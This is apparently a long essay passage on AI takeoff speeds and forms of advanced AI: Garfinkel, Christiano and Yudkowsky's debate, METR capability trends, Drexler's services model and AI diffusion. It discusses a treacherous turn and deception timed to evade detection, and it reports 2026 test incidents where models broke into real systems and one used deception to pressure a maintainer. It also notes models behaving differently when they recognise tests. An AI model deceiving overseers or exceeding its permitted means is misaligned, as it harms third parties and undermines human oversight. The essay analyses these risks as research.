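He put the chance of a very large jump, of the kind in the classic argument, below 10%. He thought there was at least a one in three chance that technological and economic change would eventually become radically faster, since AI could stop the number of human researchers from limiting progress. If that happened, he put the chance that the transition would take two years or less below 5%. He called the 10% figure "somewhat made up" and said he didn't really know where the 5% figure came from. Some readers had told him that he was discounting arguments for a jump merely because nobody had written them up properly.

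These objections lowered Garfinkel's estimate of the risk of an existential accident by roughly a factor of ten. He compared them to gaps in a mathematical proof, which leave open whether the theorem is true.

### The robot that hated dust

Some versions of the classic argument assume that AI will grow more capable regardless of progress on its goals, so researchers must work out how to give it the right goals before it becomes too powerful. Garfinkel thinks this misdescribes how developers work, because they have to solve much of that problem before they have anything worth using.

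His example is a robot that cleans houses. A common training method is to write a formula that scores the robot's behaviour, then let the robot practise until it scores well. If the formula rewards removing dust, the robot may throw out dusty valuables and rip open the sofa cushions to get at the dust inside. Adding more conditions doesn't help much, since nobody can write a line of code that separates rubbish from possessions. To make a robot that anyone would want, developers need alignment methods, such as having it learn from people's reactions or from watching a person clean. Without these methods they have no product, so they don't go on training the flawed robot until it is superintelligent.

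Learning from small failures works best when developers can easily see a fault before they rely on the system, as with Garfinkel's robot. Garfinkel also considered an AI that plans cities, an example he took from Christiano, where a bad plan might take years to show its harm. Alignment methods could then be good enough to make the system look sensible while leaving its goals slightly wrong. He also admitted that somebody who wanted to cause destruction might build the narrow-minded machine on purpose. The deadline is therefore less strict, but it still exists.

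### Christiano's slow takeoff

Christiano also expects gradual progress, but he thinks AI could still cause an existential catastrophe. In 2018 he proposed calling a takeoff slow, rather than fast, if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

Even in Christiano's slow takeoff, world output doubles in four years, which requires growth of about 19% a year, several times the present rate. As AI Impacts notes, Bostrom's slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, so Bostrom would call much of what Christiano has in mind moderate. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, a four-year doubling is followed by a two-year and then a one-year doubling, so the most dramatic changes arrive within three years of the end of the four-year doubling. Christiano expected people to notice what was happening and have some time to experiment,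 but thought they could easily fail to use that time well.

He argued that a worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, and that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would already change the world a great deal. Somebody would therefore build the worse version first and make a fortune from it. He regarded nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to this pattern in the history of technology.

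Human evolution looks like another exception, since humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees with a fairly similar brain. Christiano answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not usefulness. Developers do aim for usefulness, so he expected their systems to become useful more steadily. He was not certain, and later put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his definition, at about 30%.

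Yudkowsky responded in 2021 that he expected economic growth to stay around 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds, without years of spectacular growth first. He agreed that every technology has forerunners, but denied that a forerunner with 95% of the ideas has close to 95% of the effect. For example, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with most of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its business.

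Yudkowsky also gave the example of a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron releases on average 0.999 more, the reaction dies away, and after 10,000 generations only one neutron is left for every 22,000 at the start. If each releases 1.001, the number grows about 22,000-fold in the same time. The change in the reactor is tiny, and its physics is continuous throughout. He thought self-improving AI could cross a similar threshold. Christiano held that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought the gap might be only a month, or an hour.

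He had a separate reason for expecting no warning signs in the economy. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining delay comes from approval and administration. Better AI would shorten the design stage, which is already short. If so, very capable systems could exist for some time without raising output much.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that output can mislead even without such obstacles. For example, AI might produce 1% as much as the rest of the economy and double its output every six months, while the rest grows at 3% a year.

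| Year | Rest of the economy | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 1 | 103 | 4 | 107 |
| 2 | 106 | 16 | 122 |
| 3 | 109 | 64 | 173 |
| 4 | 113 | 256 | 369 |

Total output more than doubles in the last year, without having doubled over any earlier four-year period. By Christiano's definition the takeoff is fast, although AI output grew at the same rate throughout. Anyone watching AI itself would have seen it coming, but anyone relying on economic statistics would have had only about a year's warning. World output has come nowhere near doubling in four years, but this does not settle the argument. Yudkowsky expected no boom, and Christiano would also expect none if a takeoff had not yet begun.

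### Hidden faults and steep slopes

Bostrom's treacherous turn is an argument against the hope that people can learn from small failures. An AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to turn against people successfully would produce no small failures to learn from.

Garfinkel replied that clumsy deceivers should come before skilled ones. He recalled a robotic hand, trained in simulation, that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grip it. Children also lie long before they are good at it. Even if AI systems got away with a lie 90% of the time, he argued, people would notice some of the failed lies once many systems were in use. If each lie independently has a 90% chance of success, the chance that 50 lies all succeed is about 0.5%.

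Copies of one model may not act independently, however. A million copies share the same training and tend to reason in the same way, so if one concludes that it should wait, the others probably will too. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing does nothing, because it expects people to catch it, and that it acts once it can hide everything. Its behaviour would then change suddenly even if its ability to deceive had grown smoothly. He also thought that before that point, a weaker AI would learn to avoid whatever its operators could detect, and that most of them would misread this and be pleased with it.

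One explanation of how an AI could acquire a hidden goal, even if its developers rewarded only good behaviour, compares training with evolution. The explanation was new when Garfinkel gave the interview. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but people want many other things and use contraception. Training might likewise produce a system whose goals match the intended ones only under training conditions. Garfinkel found the analogy hard to assess and thought that longer or more varied training might remove the mismatch. If it did not, he expected people to notice early cases before they became catastrophic. This again assumes that the systems are not yet good at hiding the mismatch.

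Seeing an AI's faults helps little if the next generation arrives before anyone has fixed them. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with Mount Everest, where every spot is only slightly higher or lower than the one beside it, but you still wouldn't want to ski down. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimated that AI would take about three years to go from doing a fifth of human mental work to doing all of it.

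A simple formula shows why the slope might steepen. Suppose AI does a share *f* of the work of AI research in almost no time, and people do the rest at their usual speed. Research then goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − f)

At a share of 1%, nobody would notice a difference. At 50% research goes twice as fast, at 90% ten times and at 99% a hundred times. The share can rise smoothly from year to year, yet most of the acceleration comes at the end. In practice, experiments also take computer time, which would reduce the acceleration. Garfinkel conceded that the faster progress is, the less each of his four benefits is worth.

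### What the trends show

The trend people most often extrapolate comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR records how long skilled professionals take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software. It runs each model on every task six times and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works, and most of the tasks are tidier than real jobs.

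METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave doubling times for three periods. The longest horizon METR had then measured was about 5.3 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows what that horizon would be after a year on each trend.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | 5.3 hours becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
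| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | about 90 hours |

So a smooth trend allowed forecasts that differed almost fivefold after a single year. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, the trend since 2019 pointed to a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, but forecasts made in January seemed much too conservative a month later. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 that February, and by April METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours.

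Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could do some of the hardest tasks in the set. But a rough calculation from Lee's figures still shows acceleration. Between March 2023 and December 2024, the best time horizon rose from 4 minutes to 40, doubling about every six months. Over the next 14 months, it rose from 40 minutes to 12 hours, doubling about every three and a half months. Even if Opus 4.6 could manage only 5 hours, the doubling time would be just under five months.

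Equal multiples of task length may not be equally hard for AI, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about as difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes recent progress more impressive, because it sped up after models had passed the easier range. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how uncertainty in the human times affects the trend. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

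By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, it published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), growth remained exponential on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but models did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. This unevenness fits Garfinkel's smooth expansion better than a brain in a box, since AI has far surpassed most people at some tasks while still failing at others.

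AI has improved even faster at mathematics. The best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath problem set, was about 5% when the tier was released in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The rise looks more sudden than it was because scores are capped at 100%. The odds of solving a problem went from 19 to 1 against to about 41 to 1 in favour, which is consistent with the odds growing steadily by about 60% a month. At that rate, the score would rise from 10% to 90% in about nine months. Continuous progress can therefore make a nearly impossible test nearly useless in less time than many institutions need to agree on a response.

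In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, from 2022, Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* reports that an experimental OpenAI model did it in July 2025 under the same exam conditions as the human contestants. Yudkowsky had thought this at least twice as likely as Christiano had, so a neutral reader should roughly double the odds they give to Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's. The result is only modest evidence about a takeoff, since progress can be faster than expected without being abrupt, and both men had thought the result unlikely.

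The pace of progress has also changed within about a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes a METR investigation which found that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research, and its team had not expected so large a change. This weakens Garfinkel's first benefit, because specialists who could extrapolate the level of AI for a while still missed the change in its speed. It does not refute his 5%, which was about the whole economy.

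### The cybersecurity tests of 2026

At least the small failures that Garfinkel predicted have occurred. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued the task recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Models from Meta and Google had similar accidents, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

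Claude Mythos 5's conduct in a test that AISI ran in July is harder to blame on confusion. The model attacked a real software project and used deception to pressure its maintainer. AISI had given the model internet access and switched off its safeguards against cyber misuse, and reported that no harm resulted. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

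AISI then replayed the scenario with variations (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when AISI asked it separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. This complicates the lesson of the cleaning robot, because training had given the model a fair idea of what people would object to, as Garfinkel expected, but the model did not reliably act on it.

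In other respects the episode went as he hoped. The testers noticed the failure while it was still minor, investigated it and published what they found. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The improvement may therefore reflect better behavior in general or only recognition of the test.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test and attacks half the time when it does not. If it recognises 20% of tests, testers will see attacks in 40% of them. If a later version recognises 80%, they will see attacks in 10%. The measured rate has fallen by three quarters, but the later version is just as dangerous when it believes the situation is real. The newer models may well have improved, but a lower attack rate cannot establish that by itself. The rate would also fall in Yudkowsky's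 scenario, in which a system learns to avoid what its operators can detect.

Awareness of a test also doesn't always make a model look better. In Anthropic's four cases, the models acted recklessly while treating real systems as part of a simulation, so believing that nothing was at stake may have made them behave worse. In AISI's replays, stressing that the victim was real made no difference. Testers therefore can't apply a standard correction for test awareness, because they don't know how large its effect is or even whether it makes behavior look better or worse. They could watch how models behave in ordinary use, where models have less reason to suspect a test, but failures there affect real people before anyone can learn from them.

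## Many specialised services instead of one agent

Testing a general AI system gives little evidence of what it will do once it can act freely. Eric Drexler thought people could have all the benefits of advanced AI without giving any one system that freedom. Instead of a single superintelligent agent, his *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) described a growing collection of AI systems that each do particular jobs for a client. Together they could eventually do any job, including building new systems. Drexler called this comprehensive AI services.

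Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, wrote the report at the Future of Humanity Institute, in an office next door to Bostrom's. He published it a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early language model. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) drew a parallel with Drexler's earlier career, in which he had promoted a form of nanotechnology that did not need machines that copy themselves.

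### Research without a self-improving machine

Drexler accepts the feedback loop that Good described. If AI can gradually take over all human tasks, it can gradually take over AI research, which consists of such tasks. But this argument doesn't require any one system to do all the research or to rewrite itself.

AI researchers design training methods, search for better network layouts, write benchmarks, design chips and test products. These tasks are only loosely connected, and nobody needs to be good at all of them to do one. By 2017 researchers were using AI to find better layouts for neural networks and better rules for training them. As such tools improve, they speed up work on the other tools, so the field improves itself without any single machine improving itself. In Bostrom's growth relation, *I* would then stand for the state of the technology rather than the intelligence of one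 system.

Drexler also considers the order of events in the classic argument, in which an AI becomes good at improving AI before it is good enough at everything else to seize power. During that interval, its developers have an excellent tool for AI research. They could isolate it and let it improve itself, or they could use it to speed up their existing research, where they can inspect and test each result. Drexler thinks the second option is easier and gives up nothing of value.

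Drexler still sees no obvious limit to the pace of automated research, and he warns that familiar harms such as crime and economic disruption may arrive sooner than people expect. He argues that this research could produce a self-modifying agent but would not depend on one.

He also separates learning from use, with self-driving cars as his main example. Suppose a dangerous situation comes up once in a million hours of driving. One car driven for an hour a day would meet it about once in 2,700 years, while a fleet of a million cars would meet it about once a day. The manufacturer can collect the fleet's records, train a new version, test it and send it to every car. The cars don't have to learn anything on the road, and testers can examine the exact version that people will use.

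### Bounded tasks and general ability

A service, in Drexler's sense, is a task that a system performs for a client, who may be a person or another program. He thinks nearly all practical tasks, such as translating a page, are naturally limited in scope and duration. A superb translation system might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it would gain nothing by acquiring money or preventing its own shutdown, because the task ends when the page is finished.

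Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Drexler finds this hopeful, because it means a highly intelligent system can have a small, short-term goal. Instrumental convergence applies to agents whose goals extend into the future, and a translation system has no such goal. Drexler adds that developers who want good translations at low cost will remove any computation that doesn't help with translating, so well-optimised components would have no spare time to plan world domination.

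A task with a narrow subject can still be unbounded. In an example Drexler recalls from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery. Choosing a move within ten seconds on one particular computer, by contrast, is a bounded task. Somebody therefore has to limit the time, resources and permitted means, as well as the subject.

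Narrow services can still add up to general intelligence, which Drexler defines as an open-ended ability to develop new abilities. A collection of services has this ability if some of them build other services, even if each can do only one job. In *Book Review* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander compares evolution, which had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, with engineers, who built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines.

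One might reply that such a collection is just one large agent under another name. Drexler answers that a group of rational agents need not behave like a rational agent. Suppose three services rank designs A, B and C by different criteria, and the group goes with the majority:

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A | B | C |
| Safety | B | C | A |
| Speed of construction | C | A | B |

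Two of the three services prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No single scale of value could produce these majority preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself. This refutes the claim that the group *must* act as one agent with one goal, but the group could still be harmful, and someone could still put a single decision-maker in charge of it.

Drexler's collection of services can include agents. A self-driving car is an agent, and customers will want many others. He objects only to the idea that developers need a general, self-modifying agent to get the benefits of AI. He expected somebody to build one anyway unless others prevented it, and hoped that powerful monitoring and defence services would exist by then.

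### How services could design a bridge

Drexler uses engineering design as an example because it seems to require the abilities that worry Bostrom: modelling the world, making plans and talking to people. A regional government that wants a bridge across an estuary, for example, could divide the work as follows.

| Service | What it delivers | When the task ends |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewing | A specification of traffic, budget, clearance for ships and lifespan | The government approves the specification |
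| Proposing | Twenty designs | The computing budget runs out |
| Criticising | A list of flaws in each design | Every design has a review |
| Testing | Results for simulated storms, floods and collisions | The simulations finish |
| Presenting | A short list with costs and risks | Officials choose a design |

The presenting service can drop any design that is worse than another in every respect, without information on how much the government values money compared with durability. If one bridge costs £900 million and lasts 100 years, a second costs £1.1 billion and lasts 120, and a third costs £1.2 billion and lasts 110, the service drops the third because the second is cheaper and lasts longer. Officials then choose between the other two.

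None of these services needs a century-long goal for the bridge to last a century. The required lifespan is a number in the specification, and the long-term goal is the government's.

Construction is harder to divide among specialised services because a project may take eight years, during which suppliers may go bankrupt or the ground may turn out softer than expected. But a planning service could read the project's records every Monday and write a schedule for the week. The records would preserve what had been learned, so the service could start afresh each time.

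An AI needs a single long-term goal if a government makes it responsible for an outcome over many years. For example, the government might tell an AI to keep traffic moving across an estuary as cheaply as possible for fifty years, and give it a bank account and the power to sign contracts. The AI would then have a reason to protect its budget and authority, because losing either could make it fail. Drexler claims that clients rarely need to give an assignment like this.

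He concedes that AI will take over decisions where speed is critical, such as launching defensive missiles or trading shares. For larger decisions, he thinks quality matters more, and a system that can make an excellent decision can equally well suggest excellent options. Leaders can also take their time choosing a plan that calls for fast action, as the United States has done with nuclear strategy. He expects senior people to keep their authority unless somebody forces them out.

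### Tools and agents

The dispute over whether people would be content with AI that only advises them is older than Drexler's report. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2011 that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. Such a tool calculates the best route and displays it, whereas an agent would also take the route. Karnofsky thought that developers could nearly always choose to build a tool instead of an agent.

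The best-known reply is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. It argues partly on economic grounds that people would rather have a task done for them than be told how to do it, just as someone asking for directions would rather be driven. Human checking also takes up a larger share of the total time as AI gets faster. Suppose an AI spends nine hours on a task and a person then spends an hour checking the result. Removing the person saves a tenth of the time. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, it finishes in 5.4 minutes, and removing the person makes the process about twelve times faster.

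The person may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, human players mostly picked from moves the computer suggested. From about 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

This argument is stronger against Karnofsky than against Drexler, because Drexler's services can act without asking anyone as long as their tasks are bounded. A car that drives itself to the station gives Gwern's customer what they want without having a long-term goal. But the argument does cast doubt on Drexler's assumption that people will keep making the large decisions. Ngo describes a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice. The company then has little reason to keep the executive,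 and may give the AI an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed with Ngo that this was dangerous, and more relevant than other threats.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system learns better if it can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run next. He adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always refrain from acting. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to refrain, and it leaves out cost and safety. Many of Gwern's examples are choices *inside* a computation, such as which part of a picture to examine closely. A system can make those choices without plans for the outside world.

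The development of language models partly supports both sides. The models acquired most of their early abilities by predicting existing text, which involves no action, so intelligence depended less on agency than Gwern suggested. But Gwern noticed that GPT-3, which was trained this way, could imitate agents well, so developers who had built a good predictor had already done most of the work needed to build an agent. The shift towards post-training has since brought developers' methods closer to what Gwern recommended.

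Other writers doubt that a tool would remain a tool even if its owners wanted it to. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of asking a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. The most valuable resource may be the AI itself, so the best plan could be to let the AI act. This depends on how people word the request and whether they follow the advice. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raise a more serious concern in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whatever its developers intend. Their evidence includes OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to repair a broken test. The task was bounded in Drexler's sense, but o1 used means that its testers had not intended.

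### Whether specialised systems can compete

Ngo accepted that AI services would probably replace people in most mentally demanding jobs well before any single system could do nearly everything. He doubted that services would remain the best way to organise AI after that, because many tasks don't divide neatly. For example, while writing his comments on Drexler, he had to keep an overall impression of the theory in mind and revise it as he wrote. He could not see how one service could hold that understanding while another did the writing.

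Letting AI systems work out their own division of labour would undermine Drexler's case for safety, which relies on people understanding each service's task. Ngo observed that without this requirement, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service. Systems trained as a whole were already beating systems assembled from hand-designed parts. Many tasks also draw on the same mental abilities, so building those abilities once, in one system, might be cheaper than rebuilding them for every service.

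A general system might need to converse wittily and drive well, but Drexler found it implausible that the best way to produce both skills would be to train a single system by reinforcement learning, in which the system practises and receives scores. He expected developers to get better results by combining components that each specialised in one task.

Ngo also asked what would coordinate the services, since somebody or something has to choose which ones to use on a new task and check that their results fit together. An AI that could do this for any task would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to follow a plan for months. If it had goals of its own, it could pursue them through the services it managed. Drexler would probably answer that several bounded services could share this job too, and Ngo thought they would then disagree about whether such an arrangement could compete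 with a single agent. In the bridge example, the weekly planning service works only if reading the records afresh is nearly as good as having followed the project from the start.

Drexler himself discusses misuse, which is a separate difficulty. He imagines a system that has access to the internet, including other AI services, and is told to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet on a company's shares falling and then spread false news or crash a power grid. Every service it used might be harmless on its own. Alexander's review adds Christiano's concern that AI will be better at meeting measurable targets, such as clicks or profits, than vaguer ones, such as giving readers something worthwhile. Services could therefore strengthen some of society's worst tendencies even if each did exactly what its client asked.

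Alexander found Drexler's picture plausible for AI in 2019, but could not see why the pressure to build agents would stay weak. If a service that only writes plans is less effective than an agent that also carries them out, somebody will want the agent. He hoped that strong services would arrive first and help people defend themselves against such agents.

### Drexler's view after GPT-4

Drexler returned to his report after OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable language model than its predecessors. He thought his general account of how people develop and organise AI still fitted well, although he had not anticipated anything like language models. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but one general model could now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions.

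He saw this as less of a defeat than it might seem, because developers can adapt a general model to a particular role with extra training or written instructions, so general ability makes specialisation easier. But he conceded that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened one of his main arguments. In 2019 he had said that packing every ability into one system would add complexity for no clear benefit, and language models then showed how one system could hold a very wide range of abilities. He also concluded that general agents might be easier to build than he had believed, and that people would probably build them.

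Drexler was still worried about safety. A language model has no fixed goals of its own, but it can play the part of an AI that does, including one that plans to conquer the world. He stressed that he had always meant to add to the concerns about superintelligent agents. He took their importance for granted and wanted researchers to consider other forms of advanced AI as well. He expected the main threat to be people using AI irresponsibly, maliciously or to gain power.

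### Teams of one model in 2026

By 2026 most AI services ran on a few general models, which companies were selling as agents. Ngo and Gwern predicted both developments better than Drexler did. But developers often organise the agents in ways that resemble the designs in Drexler's report. R&D World reports that Claude Science, Anthropic's product for laboratories, has a coordinating agent that creates specialist agents for particular tasks, and a reviewer that checks their citations and calculations. All of them run on Anthropic's ordinary Claude models. The specialists share the same underlying training but have different instructions and tools.

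Narrow systems remain in use as tools for general models. Anthropic lets laboratories connect Claude Science to the models and procedures they already trust. In August 2026 the company described how two Claude models had designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, Claude chose where to bind on each target, ran open-source programs for designing and folding proteins, and screened the results. The models worked autonomously, but within limits. Anthropic gave them about 16,000 words of instructions, as eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports, and up to 12,500 hours of chip time in a 48-hour session, equivalent to about 260 chips running throughout.

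Some evidence also supports Drexler's confidence in well-tested components. Researchers asked several general AI agents to collect virus sequences from a public database, and even the best were not accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. Anthropic reports that accuracy rose to nearly 100% once the researchers gave the agents a conventional program that retrieves the data the same way every time. So a simple specialised tool can do part of a task better than a general model, even if the general model is better at managing the whole task.

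A project that Anthropic announced in September 2026 shows how a general model can work as a temporary team. The company's biologists asked Claude to search DNA databases for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, about 950 Claude agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to the 20 most promising, with a report on each, according to Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours*.

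One agent noticed evenly spaced DNA repeats beside the gene for an unusual enzyme, an arrangement resembling the bacterial system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System* describes how the agent counted the repeats, measured the gaps, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. Human scientists then confirmed in the laboratory that the repeats produce short pieces of RNA. The system's function in nature was still unknown in October.

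The originality of the find is disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had used Claude extensively for doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished work described essentially the same thing, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. The dispute is relevant to how much credit Claude deserves, but much less so to how Anthropic organised the search.

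In Drexler's terms, the search was a service. It had a client, a fixed body of data, a product and an end point, and people decided what to do with the results. None of the agents needed a goal that lasted beyond the search. Together they used about 210 million tokens (fragments of text), or roughly 220,000 each, about the length of two novels.

Drexler would not have expected all 950 to be copies of one general model, though, and the generality probably helped. The biologists asked for something "interesting", which is hard to specify. A narrow program for classifying enzymes might well have ignored the repeats, since they lay outside the gene it was meant to classify. The agent that noticed them also did the measuring, comparison and reading, where Drexler might have divided the work among four services. But copies are also likely to miss the same things, and may be poor at criticising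 one another's work.

The cybersecurity tests of 2026 show what can go wrong with such an arrangement. The Claude models that broke into real companies' systems also had a bounded task, a hacking exercise with a definite end. They acted recklessly in pursuing that task, which fits Drexler's view that a capable system can work hard on a job without having goals beyond it. But they still caused harm, because nobody had enforced the limits on the means they could use. Minsky's chess problem can therefore occur on a small scale without superintelligence.

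The most important difference from Drexler's forecast may be the source of the limits. His translator could not run a company because it had learned only to translate, so anyone who wanted an agent to do that would have had to commission one. Claude's role in the enzyme search was narrow because of its instructions, its tools and the length of the session. A customer can turn much the same model into a long-running agent by changing the prompt, extending the session and connecting it to a bank account.

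## The slow spread of AI from laboratory to everyday use

A customer can connect a model to a bank account in an afternoon, but a hospital or an insurer may first need years to settle who is responsible for the model's mistakes, how much it may spend and which existing procedures it replaces. Narayanan and Kapoor, of Princeton University, think such delays will determine how fast AI changes the world. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they predicted that AI would transform the economy over decades, even if models kept improving quickly.

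Narayanan and Kapoor also call electricity and the internet "normal" technologies, so they don't use the word to mean minor. They expect AI to spread much as those technologies did, and they think people can and should keep control of it. Their essay is therefore partly a forecast and partly advice. It describes what they consider the median outcome, without giving probabilities.

### From new method to reorganised workplace

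The usual account of how technologies spread has three stages: invention, innovation (turning the invention into products) and diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor split diffusion into two stages, because a person can learn to use a tool much faster than an organisation can restructure around it. Narayanan set out the resulting four stages in slides for a World Bank conference, using software as the example.

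| Stage | Example | How researchers measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | Trials of how much the product helps | Capable models are still unreliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users have to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
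| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

The limit on methods is the least convincing of the four. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades and have now relied on the transformer for most of the past ten years. But models have improved very quickly using that one design, as METR's time horizons show. The essay's main argument doesn't depend on this limit, because it is supposed to hold however fast methods advance.

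Products lag behind methods because a high test score doesn't guarantee useful work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but answering exam questions isn't a lawyer's job. Narayanan and Kapoor think the tasks that are easiest to measure are the least like professional work, according to *Lab vs. Life*, a summary of the essay that they reviewed. Developers often discover what a product lacks only when people use it. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each version had to drive safely in fairly easy conditions before its developers could collect data in harder ones.

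The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. On this view, self-driving cars took so long because present AI needs far more data than people do, and a better learner would need less. That is a good reply about learning, but a manufacturer also has to show that its car is safe. If a dangerous situation comes up once in a million hours, as in Drexler's example, testers need millions of hours of driving or a very good simulation to see how the car handles it, however quickly the car learned to drive.

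Early adopters run into the same problem with rare and serious errors. Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

A tool can classify most patients correctly and still be useless. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and a tool catches a third of them while wrongly flagging 15% of the others. It classifies about 82% of patients correctly, but it produces about 143 false alerts and only 17 correct ones, so a doctor who responds to every alert wastes about eight visits out of nine. Hospitals have good reason to be slow to adopt such a tool. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or make an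 insurance claim, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

Adaptation takes longest, and their main example is the factory. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference keynote, Narayanan describes how factories took about 40 years to adapt to electricity. A single large steam engine used to drive all the machines in a factory through gears and belts. Owners first replaced steam with electric power and kept everything else the same, which gained them little. The real advantage of electricity was that it could be delivered wherever it was needed, so owners could arrange the building around an assembly line. They also had to change how they trained and hired workers, and governments had to write new labour laws.

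The economist Paul David had drawn the same comparison for computers. David (1990) noted that productivity growth slowed in both Britain and the United States between 1890 and 1913, while electricity was spreading. Some engineers had foreseen by 1900 what electricity would do for factories, so a lack of vision can't explain the whole delay.

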